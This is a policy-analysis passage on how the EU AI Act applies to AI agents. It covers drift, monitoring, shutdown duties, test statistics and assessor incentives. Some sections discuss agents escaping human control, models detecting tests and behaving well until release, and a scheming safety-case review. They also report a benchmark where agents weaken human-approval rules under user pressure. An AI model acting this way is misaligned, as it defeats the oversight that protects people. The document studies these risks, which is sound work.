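If the agent needs a new assessment, the provider repeats the internal procedure and signs a new declaration. This is much less burdensome than returning to a notified body, but the provider still has a reason to classify each change as minor.

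### Untraceable drift, and when a system is still the same

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell an AI agent for a high-risk use if it cannot trace drift in the agent's behaviour. They divide changes at runtime into three groups. Behaviour that the provider anticipated, tested and documented, including learning within a single session, is part of the assessed system. Retraining the model on data from use may be a substantial modification if the provider did not assess it beforehand. The hardest cases are emergent changes, such as new ways of combining tools, memory that builds up across sessions, or tactics for avoiding oversight. A provider that cannot detect such drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, so they infer that the provider fails the requirements on logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

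The argument is stronger because it does not require the drift to count as a substantial modification. Its best support is Article 12, which requires logs to record events relevant to identifying a substantial modification. An agent whose drift leaves no trace fails that requirement almost by definition. The case is weaker under Article 15, which calls only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and for systems "as resilient as possible". A provider could reply that it has done what the state of the art allows, and Nannini and colleagues themselves say that validated methods for evaluating agents barely exist. In April 2026 they also described this as current law, but the requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

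Whether drift can be traced depends largely on what the provider records. An agent's memory is usually stored text, which a provider can copy. Nannini and colleagues propose saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the baseline from the assessment, and starting a review when the difference passes a threshold. With these saved versions, a provider can run the same case through the old and new agent and check whether a different answer reflects drift or random variation. Their conclusion therefore mainly rules out agents whose providers keep careless records, rather than all agents with memories.

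It is also compatible with the exemption for predetermined changes. A provider could describe limits instead of individual changes. For example, it could state that the memory will grow but that the ranking of a fixed set of test CVs will not move by more than a given amount. Annex IV arguably allows this, because it covers changes in performance. Traceable drift within the limits would then be predetermined, but untraceable drift could not qualify because nobody could show that it had stayed within them.

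Ferrario doubts that advance lists can work, calling it "practically untenable" to anticipate and analyse every permissible change. Drawing on the philosophy of artefacts, Ferrario instead identifies an AI system by its function, its profile of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its level, a single score for how well it meets those commitments. A changed system is still the same system if all three stay the same. The score can be divided into bands, so that small fluctuations make no difference and a new assessment is considered when the score moves into another band.

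Ferrario's approach suits an agent with a memory because it measures results and needs no list of changes. But its single score conflicts with the Act, because under Article 3(23) a change counts if it affects compliance with any one of the requirements. Suppose the recruitment agent becomes more accurate overall but treats older applicants worse. Its combined score might stay in the same band, and Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one dimension may be tolerable if the others stay high. Under the Act, however, the gain in accuracy cannot make up for the loss of fairness. The approach would fit the exemption better if it set a separate minimum for each requirement. Providers would also choose the weights themselves, though Ferrario wants them to declare and justify their choice in a standard format.

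Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time are the same system. If two employers use the recruitment agent and one copy turns out to discriminate, the authority has to decide whether the provider must correct the other as well. Under Ferrario's criterion, evidence about one copy stops applying to the other once their scores differ. This rule is reasonable for test results but would be a bad one for warnings, because both copies learned in the same way.

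### Monitoring and incident reports

The test for substantial modification can be applied only once someone has noticed a change. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring throughout the system's lifetime so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover the system's interactions with other AI systems. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but sensitive operational data from police deployers are exempt.

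The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can check it before release, but the provider largely decides what it contains. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. An assessor reviewing the documentation could therefore find it hard to object to a plan that samples an agent's decisions once a year.

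The marked-up Act from Osborne Clarke requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the logs under their control for only six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If an agent drifts slowly over two years, the technical documentation for the original version will still exist, but the logs showing how it changed may not.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms below.

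| Harm | Latest time for the report, after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must also report a widespread infringement within two days. These limits are maximums, because the report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the harm. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

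The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. The duty is better suited to sudden accidents than to drift. If an agent escapes its limits without causing any of the listed harms, nobody has to report a serious incident, although the provider must still tell the authorities if it learns that the system presents a risk. Discrimination by a recruitment agent would count as a breach of fundamental rights, but it may show up only in statistics on thousands of applicants, and the reporting period doesn't start until someone has noticed it.

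The provider must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An agent with a memory can alter itself by continuing to work, so its provider would have to save a copy of the agent's state straight away. The article does not mention this step.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that supervision after the event can manage the risks of such systems. They argue that regulation assumes the responsible firm can foresee and control risks, and that agents make both harder. Knowledge is also split between the developer, which knows a model's weaknesses, and the business using it, which knows its uses. Microsoft funded the research and, as a supplier of both models and agents, would be affected by the proposal to spread responsibility along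 the supply chain. The concern about speed is reasonable, since an agent can make thousands of decisions before the fifteen-day reporting deadline. But that deadline does not delay the provider's separate duty to correct a faulty system immediately.

When it published its draft guidance, the European Commission expected incident reporting to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, and Articles 72 and 73 have no separate start date. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the most natural reading is that the two articles have formally applied since August 2026 but do not yet bind anyone.

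### Four meanings of shutdown

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, someone may have to stop the system. Writers on AI regulation use "shutdown" to mean at least four different things.

The first is an operator's stop function. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build the measure in or specify one for the deployer to set up. For an agent with many tasks in progress, Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the actions that depend on a disputed step. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model obeys a stop instruction.

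Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". But the Act imposes no general duty to build in a way to disable a system remotely, so a firm that sold downloadable copies may have to ask its customers to turn the agent off.

Withdrawal and recall are the traditional remedies of product law. A provider can carry them out voluntarily, or an authority can order them. The AI Act defines recall more broadly than older product law, to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Because the definition covers any measure "aiming" at the result, a provider may have carried out a recall even though some copies are still running.

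In its most demanding sense, a shutdown duty would require the ability to stop every copy of a system. The AI Act contains no such duty. The European Parliament addressed a related idea in its non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. Under a model licence annexed to the resolution, designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". Each robot would have its own switch, which is closer to Article 14 of the AI Act than to central control over all copies.

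California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. An early version of the bill extended this to copies and derivatives of the model. Open-source developers objected that they could not switch off a model that strangers had downloaded. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, then narrowed the definition to cover training and only those copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the final version would not have required developers to stop every copy. Companies renting out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's training or use of models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because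 it singled out models by size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

### Machinery, and copies the provider does not control

The AI Act lets a provider respond to an unplanned change with a new assessment, but the EU's Machinery Regulation relies more on limits built into the product. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Even while it is learning, the machine must be unable to change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and its operators may not make such changes either. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and movement space.

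An inspector can measure how far a robot arm reaches. An office agent does not physically move, so the nearest equivalent is a limit on its permissions. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails, which should have access only to functions for reading them so that it cannot send or delete anything, whatever instructions it is given.

The regulation also has stricter rules on records. A self-evolving machine must record data on its safety software's decisions and keep the data available for a year. Records of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years. Most machines also need an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks.

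These measures differ greatly in what they can do about a copy outside the provider's control, such as a program on a customer's own server or a robot in a factory with no internet connection.

| Measure | Effect on a copy the provider does not control |
|---|---|
| Operator's stop function (AI Act) | Works if the deployer has kept it and chooses to use it |
| Disabling by the provider (AI Act) | Works only with a remote switch or the deployer's help |
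| Withdrawal | Prevents further supply, but running copies continue |
| Recall | Depends on finding the deployers and on their cooperation |
| Full shutdown (SB 1047, vetoed) | None, since the definition excludes such copies |
| Built-in limits (Machinery Regulation) | Remain in force unless someone alters the machine |
| Logs (Machinery Regulation) | Help to explain an accident afterwards, but stop nothing |
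| Emergency stop (Machinery Regulation) | Works for anyone who can reach it |

Stop functions and limits built in before release reach more copies than later orders to the provider do, and an assessor can test them in advance. But a skilled user can remove them much more easily from software than from a machine, especially if the provider has published the model for anyone to download. The Omnibus reflects this difference in only one place, a recital on the new ban on apps that make sexual images without consent. Under that recital, the corrective measures expected of a provider after a safeguard fails depend on how it released the system, with open-source release as the example. The rules on high-risk systems contain nothing similar.

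### Systems released before the dates

Many agents may be exempt from all these duties, including monitoring and incident reporting, for years. Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are subject only to the Act's bans until their design changes significantly or, for public authorities, until 2030.

The exemption extends to later units of the same type and model, so a firm could sell one copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027 and thousands afterwards without any certification. The gap Ferrario identified matters here too, because the Act has no test for whether a later copy is still the same type and model.

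A recital to the original Act treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of substantial modification refers to what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, and these older systems never had one. There is therefore no assessed baseline to measure the change against, and the exemption for predetermined changes cannot apply. A provider would probably argue that a growing memory leaves the design unchanged. If that argument succeeded, the agent could drift indefinitely without coming under the high-risk rules. It would be much harder to argue that replacing the underlying model leaves the design unchanged, so the provider has a reason to keep an old model in service even when a newer one would be safer.

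## Theory: what tests can show and when penalties deter

An assessor who tests an AI agent sees a small sample of what it will do and must infer the rest. The statistical limits on that inference are the same whether the provider or a notified body runs the tests. Whether the provider tests honestly is a separate question, which depends on what it gains by cutting corners and what it risks.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

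Suppose a recruitment agent must wrongly reject a qualified applicant less than once in 1,000 applications. An assessor runs it on n test applications and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the assessor may claim that the rate is below p only if an agent failing at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

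(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the bound is 2,994.2, so the assessor needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, the assessor needs 29,956. When p is small, the required n is close to 3/p, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million tasks at that rate | Working hours, if a person checks each trial in five minutes |
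|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 | 25,000 |

Running 30,000 trials of a software agent may take only a few hours. Checking whether each result was right usually takes more work, and may require a person when the result is a judgment such as "qualified applicant".

A clean run means that the test would pass at most one in twenty agents that fail at the stated rate or worse, not that the agent is 95% likely to be safe. A good agent can also fail the test. One that errs once in 10,000 applications, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one error in 2,995 trials. Its provider could plan a longer test that tolerates a single error, which takes about 4,740 trials, but it has to choose that plan before seeing any results. Otherwise it could repeat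 the short test until a run came out clean. An agent that fails at a rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen runs. An assessor therefore needs the records of every run, but under internal control no outsider sees the discarded ones unless an authority asks for them.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same bound to published safety tests. AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of one in 100. It is far too small to rule out one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would produce no harmful answers to the 520 prompts about 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

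Tests by skilled attackers can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a team's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would be at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But those percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real rates would require models already known to be safe or unsafe. If the attack succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of safety.

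### New versions, memory and changed conditions

Clean trials count only for the version tested. Suppose a provider updates its agent every month and runs 250 clean trials on each version. After a year it can truthfully advertise 3,000 trials without a failure, but only 250 of those trials were run on the version on sale, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as one in 84. Testing every version to the standard of one in 1,000 would take 35,940 trials a year.

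The provider can reuse some of the old evidence if it can show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour. Trials on the old version cannot show this, so the provider needs an argument based on the design. An agent that writes to its memory after each task is, strictly speaking, a new version every time. The assessor could wipe the memory before each trial, but the result would then apply to a newly installed agent, not one that an employer had used for six months.

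Stored progress also changes what a clean record means when an agent can try repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task, such as an agent acquiring its own computing resources, as a chain of stages to be passed in order. Suppose there are four stages, each attempt at a stage has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the agent gets 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the task with a probability of about one in ten billion. If it keeps each stage it has passed, the probability is about four in a million, some 40,000 times higher.

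In a second example, an evaluator starts the agent ten times at each of four stages, and it fails every time. If failure erases all progress, these results support the conclusion, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only ten attempts. So a test report on an agent with a memory should state what the agent retained between attempts. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than from the test's prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption.

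These figures are unreliable if the test cases differ from real ones. Suppose one application in 50 arrives in a format the test never included, and the agent wrongly rejects a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 500, but the assessor could run a million failure-free trials on the other formats without detecting these errors. Testing reworded copies of the same few cases also makes the figures unreliable, because the trials are not independent and the effective n is much smaller than the reported number.

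Even when test conditions match use, a model may answer orders of magnitude more queries after release than it did in testing, so a failure too rare for the test to catch can still happen many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes giving each test query a continuous score for how close the model comes to failing, then extrapolating the highest scores to the number of queries expected in use. This could considerably reduce the number of trials needed, but it replaces a bound that needs few assumptions with a forecast that depends on the highest scores continuing to grow with the number of queries as they did in the test.

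### The miles needed to prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

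That is the most favourable case, because it assumes the car kills no one during the test. Measuring a death rate near the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. The same fleet would need roughly 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Tests for more common harms need far fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to bound the injury rate at the human level, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate.

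*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 reply on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if its makers knew nothing about it except the miles it had driven. Real developers take many precautions before driving starts, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The objection is sound and applies equally to agents. But it means that more of the proof must come from the earlier evidence, and the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

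Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers should combine road tests with simulation and pilot studies, and that regulators should plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence arrives. A recruitment agent is easier to test because trials are cheap and nobody dies in them, but its failures are harder to identify. Everyone agrees on what counts as a fatal crash, whereas a wrongful rejection may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

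### What undecidability rules out

Assessors cannot always make up for incomplete testing by analysing the program itself, because no method can determine for every program whether it is harmless. This limit comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can work out. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

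Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the halting problem to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will do harm. If a perfect harm-checker existed, it could be used to determine whether any given program halts. The method is to write a new program that first runs the given one in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the given one halts, so checking the new program for harm would settle whether the given one halts. No procedure can settle this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained, where a superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human and able to run any program.

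The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. A regulator does not need one, because it can require the provider to submit a system simple enough to analyse and refuse approval to anything it cannot verify. Some harmless systems would fail, but a checker that can return "not proved" is consistent with the theorem. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for restricted software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hard problems people would want it to solve. That loss of usefulness is a weak objection to restricting an agent that only ranks job applicants.

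A stop function outside the model also avoids the problem, in this case because it does not have to predict harm. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, which requires the controller to predict harm. A switch that cuts an agent's power or cancels its passwords halts harmless and dangerous agents alike. An engineer can verify the switch without understanding the model, provided that the model cannot alter it. This verification would cover only what the switch controls. The switch could not recall an email that the agent had already sent, and someone still has to decide when to press it.

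*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a common industrial example, a light barrier that shuts a machine down when somebody crosses it. The paper also gives a numerical reason for keeping such devices separate from the AI. Under the international standard for safety electronics, the most critical safety functions may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Machine-learning models for common classification tasks usually err between once in ten and once in 1,000 cases, even after much work to improve them. Newer models may do better on some tasks, but by the earlier formula, showing that one met the standard would take 30,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure.

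Simple protective devices limit performance. As Adler and Klaes point out, a robot that stops whenever a person comes near gets less done than one that steers around people. A provider under commercial pressure will want to replace the simple device with a more sophisticated one, which is again hard to verify.

### Agents that may be unsafe to test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) argues that for some future agents, testing is itself the problem. In its account of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, people may control the reward and withhold it. A sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead can then secure more reward by removing their control, given the opportunity. The paper extends this argument to "long-term planning agents" in general, meaning algorithms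 that favour the plans they predict will better serve a goal over a long period.

An assessor would want to know whether such an agent would escape human control if it could. Giving it a real opportunity to do so might cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent. The assessor could offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises the fake has a strong incentive to behave well until its release. Safe and unsafe agents would then both pass, so no number of clean trials could distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

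Much depends on how reliably an agent can recognise a test. An assessor can run thousands of fake opportunities to misbehave, and an unsafe agent that mistook one in 1,000 for the real thing would probably be caught within 3,000. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Cohen answered that such tricks would work only until agents became capable enough, so years of successful tests on weaker agents would not show how stronger ones would behave. Some models can already distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about an international scientific review. Experiments are needed to establish how often they do so.

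A ban also needs a boundary, which would have to rely on rough indicators such as a list of dangerous capabilities and the amount of computation used in training. Cohen accepted in the interview that the ban would stop some long-term planning agents that would be harmless or even "magnificent", and would relax it once scientists could verify that an agent was safe. One candidate for such an agent is Cohen's restricted design, which works in a sealed room and seeks reward only within the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the world outside. Cohen admitted that this would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

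By contrast, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls for compulsory tests before release, tied to standard levels of agency and comparable to crash tests for cars. The two proposals are compatible at most levels of agency. A recruitment agent that cannot escape human control can be tested safely, whatever its faults. The proposals conflict over agents near the top of the scale, whose test results may no longer be meaningful. If Cohen and colleagues are right about those agents, no conformity assessment based on behaviour could certify them.

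### Safety cases and staged release

People who would rather regulate powerful systems than ban them often propose a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as a report in which the developer defines "safe enough" and argues, with evidence, that the system meets that definition under specified conditions of use. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

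A safety case can combine evidence that no single test could supply. Buhl and colleagues sketch one whose objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. No developer could demonstrate that by counting trials without an incident, so it would argue that the system lacks the skills to cause such an event, or that its safeguards would stop it. Adler and Klaes add that a supplier can write a safety case for its component, stating the assumptions under which its guarantees hold, and the manufacturer can build on it. This would suit agents well, because their providers often depend on another company's model.

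The argument in a safety case can contain errors, as can the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about four person-months on a safety case Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that an AI system pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it understood its situation and matched the best humans at acting covertly. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which software caused severe harm without stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The reviewers also could not determine whether the argument covered only the model or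 also the memory and tools that people might attach to it, which is a serious omission when the system is an agent.

Doubts about individual claims also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure of all ten. Claims that share a common cause can't simply be multiplied this way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that calculated confidence can quickly fall to zero in a large argument unless someone adjusts the figures by hand. A reviewer who adjusts them could reach whatever answer the developer wants.

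Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases from the standpoint of older safety engineering. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. AI developers tend to write the case after building the system and to rest it on their failure to find problems. Feakins and colleagues warn that the result can be "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues themselves acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

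Staged release addresses a different weakness, the gap between test conditions and real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists release to limited groups of users among the ways to reduce risk. Suppose an agent has an undetected failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks. A first stage of 3,000 real tasks would produce about three failures, and someone checking the results would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Releasing the agent at once for a million tasks would produce about 1,000 failures. The small first stage limits the damage and shows how the agent performs in real use.

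Staged release works for failures that are frequent, visible and tolerable in small numbers. It does not protect against an agent that behaves well until the last stage, or against a first failure that nobody can undo. The early users must also resemble the later ones, and the provider must keep the agent unchanged between stages or start counting again.

### Assessors paid by the firms they assess

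The calculations so far assume that the assessor reports what it finds. Economic models of paid certification and credit rating drop that assumption. In credit rating, for example, the company that issues a bond commonly pays the agency that rates it. The assessor in these models earns money from a client that may leave if it dislikes the verdict, and loses money if outsiders discover that it approved something bad.

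In a simple model, an assessor does better financially by being honest if q × V is greater than F, where F is the future income it would lose by refusing a client, V is the value of the business it would lose if someone exposed a false approval, and q is the probability of exposure. If the client is worth 40,000 euros and the business 2 million euros, the risk of exposure has to be above 2% for the assessor to stay honest. If the client is worth 400,000 euros, it has to be above 20%. An assessor that depends on a few large AI developers is therefore under more pressure to approve their systems than one with hundreds of small customers.

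Reputation can keep assessors honest when buyers care about the verdict, since a certificate from a firm that passes everything is worthless to them. This protection is weaker when the law requires a certificate, because the provider then needs one to sell, even if no customer trusts it, and may prefer the most lenient designated assessor. q is probably low for an agent whose faults emerge slowly, because by the time anyone notices them, the provider can blame a later update.

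Letting providers choose their assessor causes trouble even if every assessor is honest. If each assessor wrongly passes a faulty agent 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a provider that can try three and use the best result gets the agent through 27% of the time. The more the requirements depend on judgment, the more assessors will differ and the more a provider can gain from shopping around. EU rules limit this by having notified bodies share their refusals, and the Omnibus limits it where the Commission assigns the assessor. Assignment also reduces F, because a refused client cannot take its business elsewhere. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own product, so F becomes the whole profit from releasing it.

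Field studies of paid inspectors can measure how large these effects are. The models establish only which conditions make them worse.

### When a penalty deters

The same reasoning applies to the provider. If a firm cares only about money, it complies when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it would gain by not complying:

detection probability × penalty > gain from non-compliance

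A firm with a turnover of 1 billion euros and a fine cap of 3% of turnover risks at most 30 million euros. If skipping a conformity assessment would save it 40,000 euros, a detection probability of about 0.13% (40,000 / 30,000,000) is enough to deter it. Even a very weak authority could achieve that. But if the assessment would also delay the product at a cost of 5 million euros, most of the incentive to skip it comes from the delay, and the authority needs a detection probability of about 17%.

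These thresholds assume the maximum fine. If the firm expects to pay only a tenth of it, 3 million euros, the first threshold rises to 1.3%. No probability of detection would then deter the second violation, because the gain of 5 million euros exceeds the fine. An order to withdraw the product, damages and lost customers all add to the penalty. If they would cost the firm 20 million euros on top of the full fine, 10% detection is enough to prevent the violation that gains the firm 5 million euros.

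The chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on the duty. An authority can find a missing declaration by asking for it. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, the authority has to select the firm, test the agent and see a failure. It has a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 trials. If it inspects one provider in twenty, the probability of detection is about 1.3%. That is enough to deter a firm that would save 40,000 euros by not complying, but not one that would save 5 million. To raise the probability to 17%, the authority would have to inspect nearly two-thirds of all providers with 300 trials per agent, or fewer than one in five with 2,995 trials. A single failure may still not prove an infringement when the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

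Duties to stop or withdraw a running system need a separate calculation because the gain from disobeying grows every day. If an agent earns its provider 200,000 euros a day, a month's delay brings in 6 million euros, and a fixed fine of 30 million would deter that delay only if the chance of detection were at least 20%. After five months the earnings would equal the fine, and a firm that cared only about money would keep the agent running even if it were certain to be caught. A penalty that rises with each day of delay removes the incentive to delay, provided that the authority knows the agent is still running.

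## Experiments on AI systems: can an assessor measure compliance?

A penalty deters only if someone can detect the breach, and for an AI agent, detection depends on what an assessor can measure. The assessor needs to know how the agent behaves, whether a person can stop it and whether its documentation shows compliance. After release, the assessor also needs to know whether the model on sale is the one that passed the assessment, and whether the agent has stayed safe while learning from its work. Researchers have run experiments on most of these questions since 2024.

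### Behaviour under gradual pressure

Most safety benchmarks score only what a model writes, including some, such as AIR-Bench, that take their risk categories from regulations and policies. An agent can write a reassuring answer while it switches off an alarm, so an assessor has to inspect what the agent changed.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built around the AI Act. The researchers gave nine language models an office workspace and three tools for listing, reading and writing files. A simulated employee made a series of requests. In one scenario, the employee asks the agent to explain the company's rules for releasing software, then to make a harmless correction. The employee then complains about a deadline and finally asks for a change that would remove the need for human approval. The agent fails only if the file ends up in an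 unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance.

The benchmark has 157 scenarios, 22 of which are harmless controls. Across 1,403 scored requests, the models made the unsafe change 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, 92.9%. The models did worst in scenarios about loss of control, in which the agent weakens an approval rule or some other check on an AI system. Their average failure rate there was 93.3%, and no model's rate was below 70%. The percentages imply that there were only ten such scenarios and that each model attempted each one once.

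Another 20 scenarios were set in areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job candidates. Failure rates ranged from 10% to 100%. Even a perfect score on 20 scenarios would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The overall failure rate may be too low. Fixed rules and a language model judged each file, and when they couldn't decide whether it was unsafe, the researchers did not count a failure. If all 278 such cases were failures, the overall rate would be 64%. On the other hand, the test software didn't stop the agents from editing approval rules. Bisconti and colleagues expect that standard controls, such as requiring a person to approve changes to important files, would reduce the failures.

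The software around the model also has a large effect on test results. When GPT-5.3 Codex ran in the Codex coding program instead of the researchers' own software, its failure rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it also rarely edited files when the request was harmless. An assessor who looked only at the failure rate would have judged the agent safe without noticing that it did almost nothing. Bisconti and colleagues therefore calculated a score that rewards an agent for doing harmless tasks while avoiding unsafe changes. The model's score fell from 68.5% to 0.6% in the Codex program. An assessor should therefore test the finished agent, including its software, and check that it still does its job.

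### From a failed test to a breach

Bisconti and colleagues argue that when an agent rewrites its own approval rules under gradual pressure from a user, this is evidence that its provider has not complied with the AI Act. Article 9(5)(a) requires the provider of a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce risks through design, and Article 17 requires a quality management system that ensures compliance. They regard gradual pressure as reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they conclude that the provider has fallen short on both articles. They also cite a recital to the Act, which states that a system should not be able to override its own operational constraints, but only as support.

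A provider could answer this argument in several ways. The Act requires design measures only as far as they are technically feasible, and it sets no maximum failure rate. A model is not a high-risk system until someone supplies it for a listed use. Bisconti and colleagues respond that a general-purpose assistant is intended for every use that its terms do not consistently forbid. If an employer uses one to filter job applications, its seller would then owe the provider's duties. They base this partly on draft guidelines, which are not binding. Finally, the product on sale may have controls that were absent from the benchmark. A failed benchmark is a good reason for an authority to demand the provider's own test results, but it would not prove an infringement. Repeated failures by the finished product in its intended use would be much stronger evidence.

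Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that an agent that edits the file containing its own limits may have undergone a substantial modification and need a new assessment. This is hard to reconcile with their point about foreseeable misuse. A provider that described the risk in its original assessment could say it had foreseen the change, which would then not count as a substantial modification under the legal definition. The two arguments can succeed together only against a provider that should have foreseen the change and didn't.

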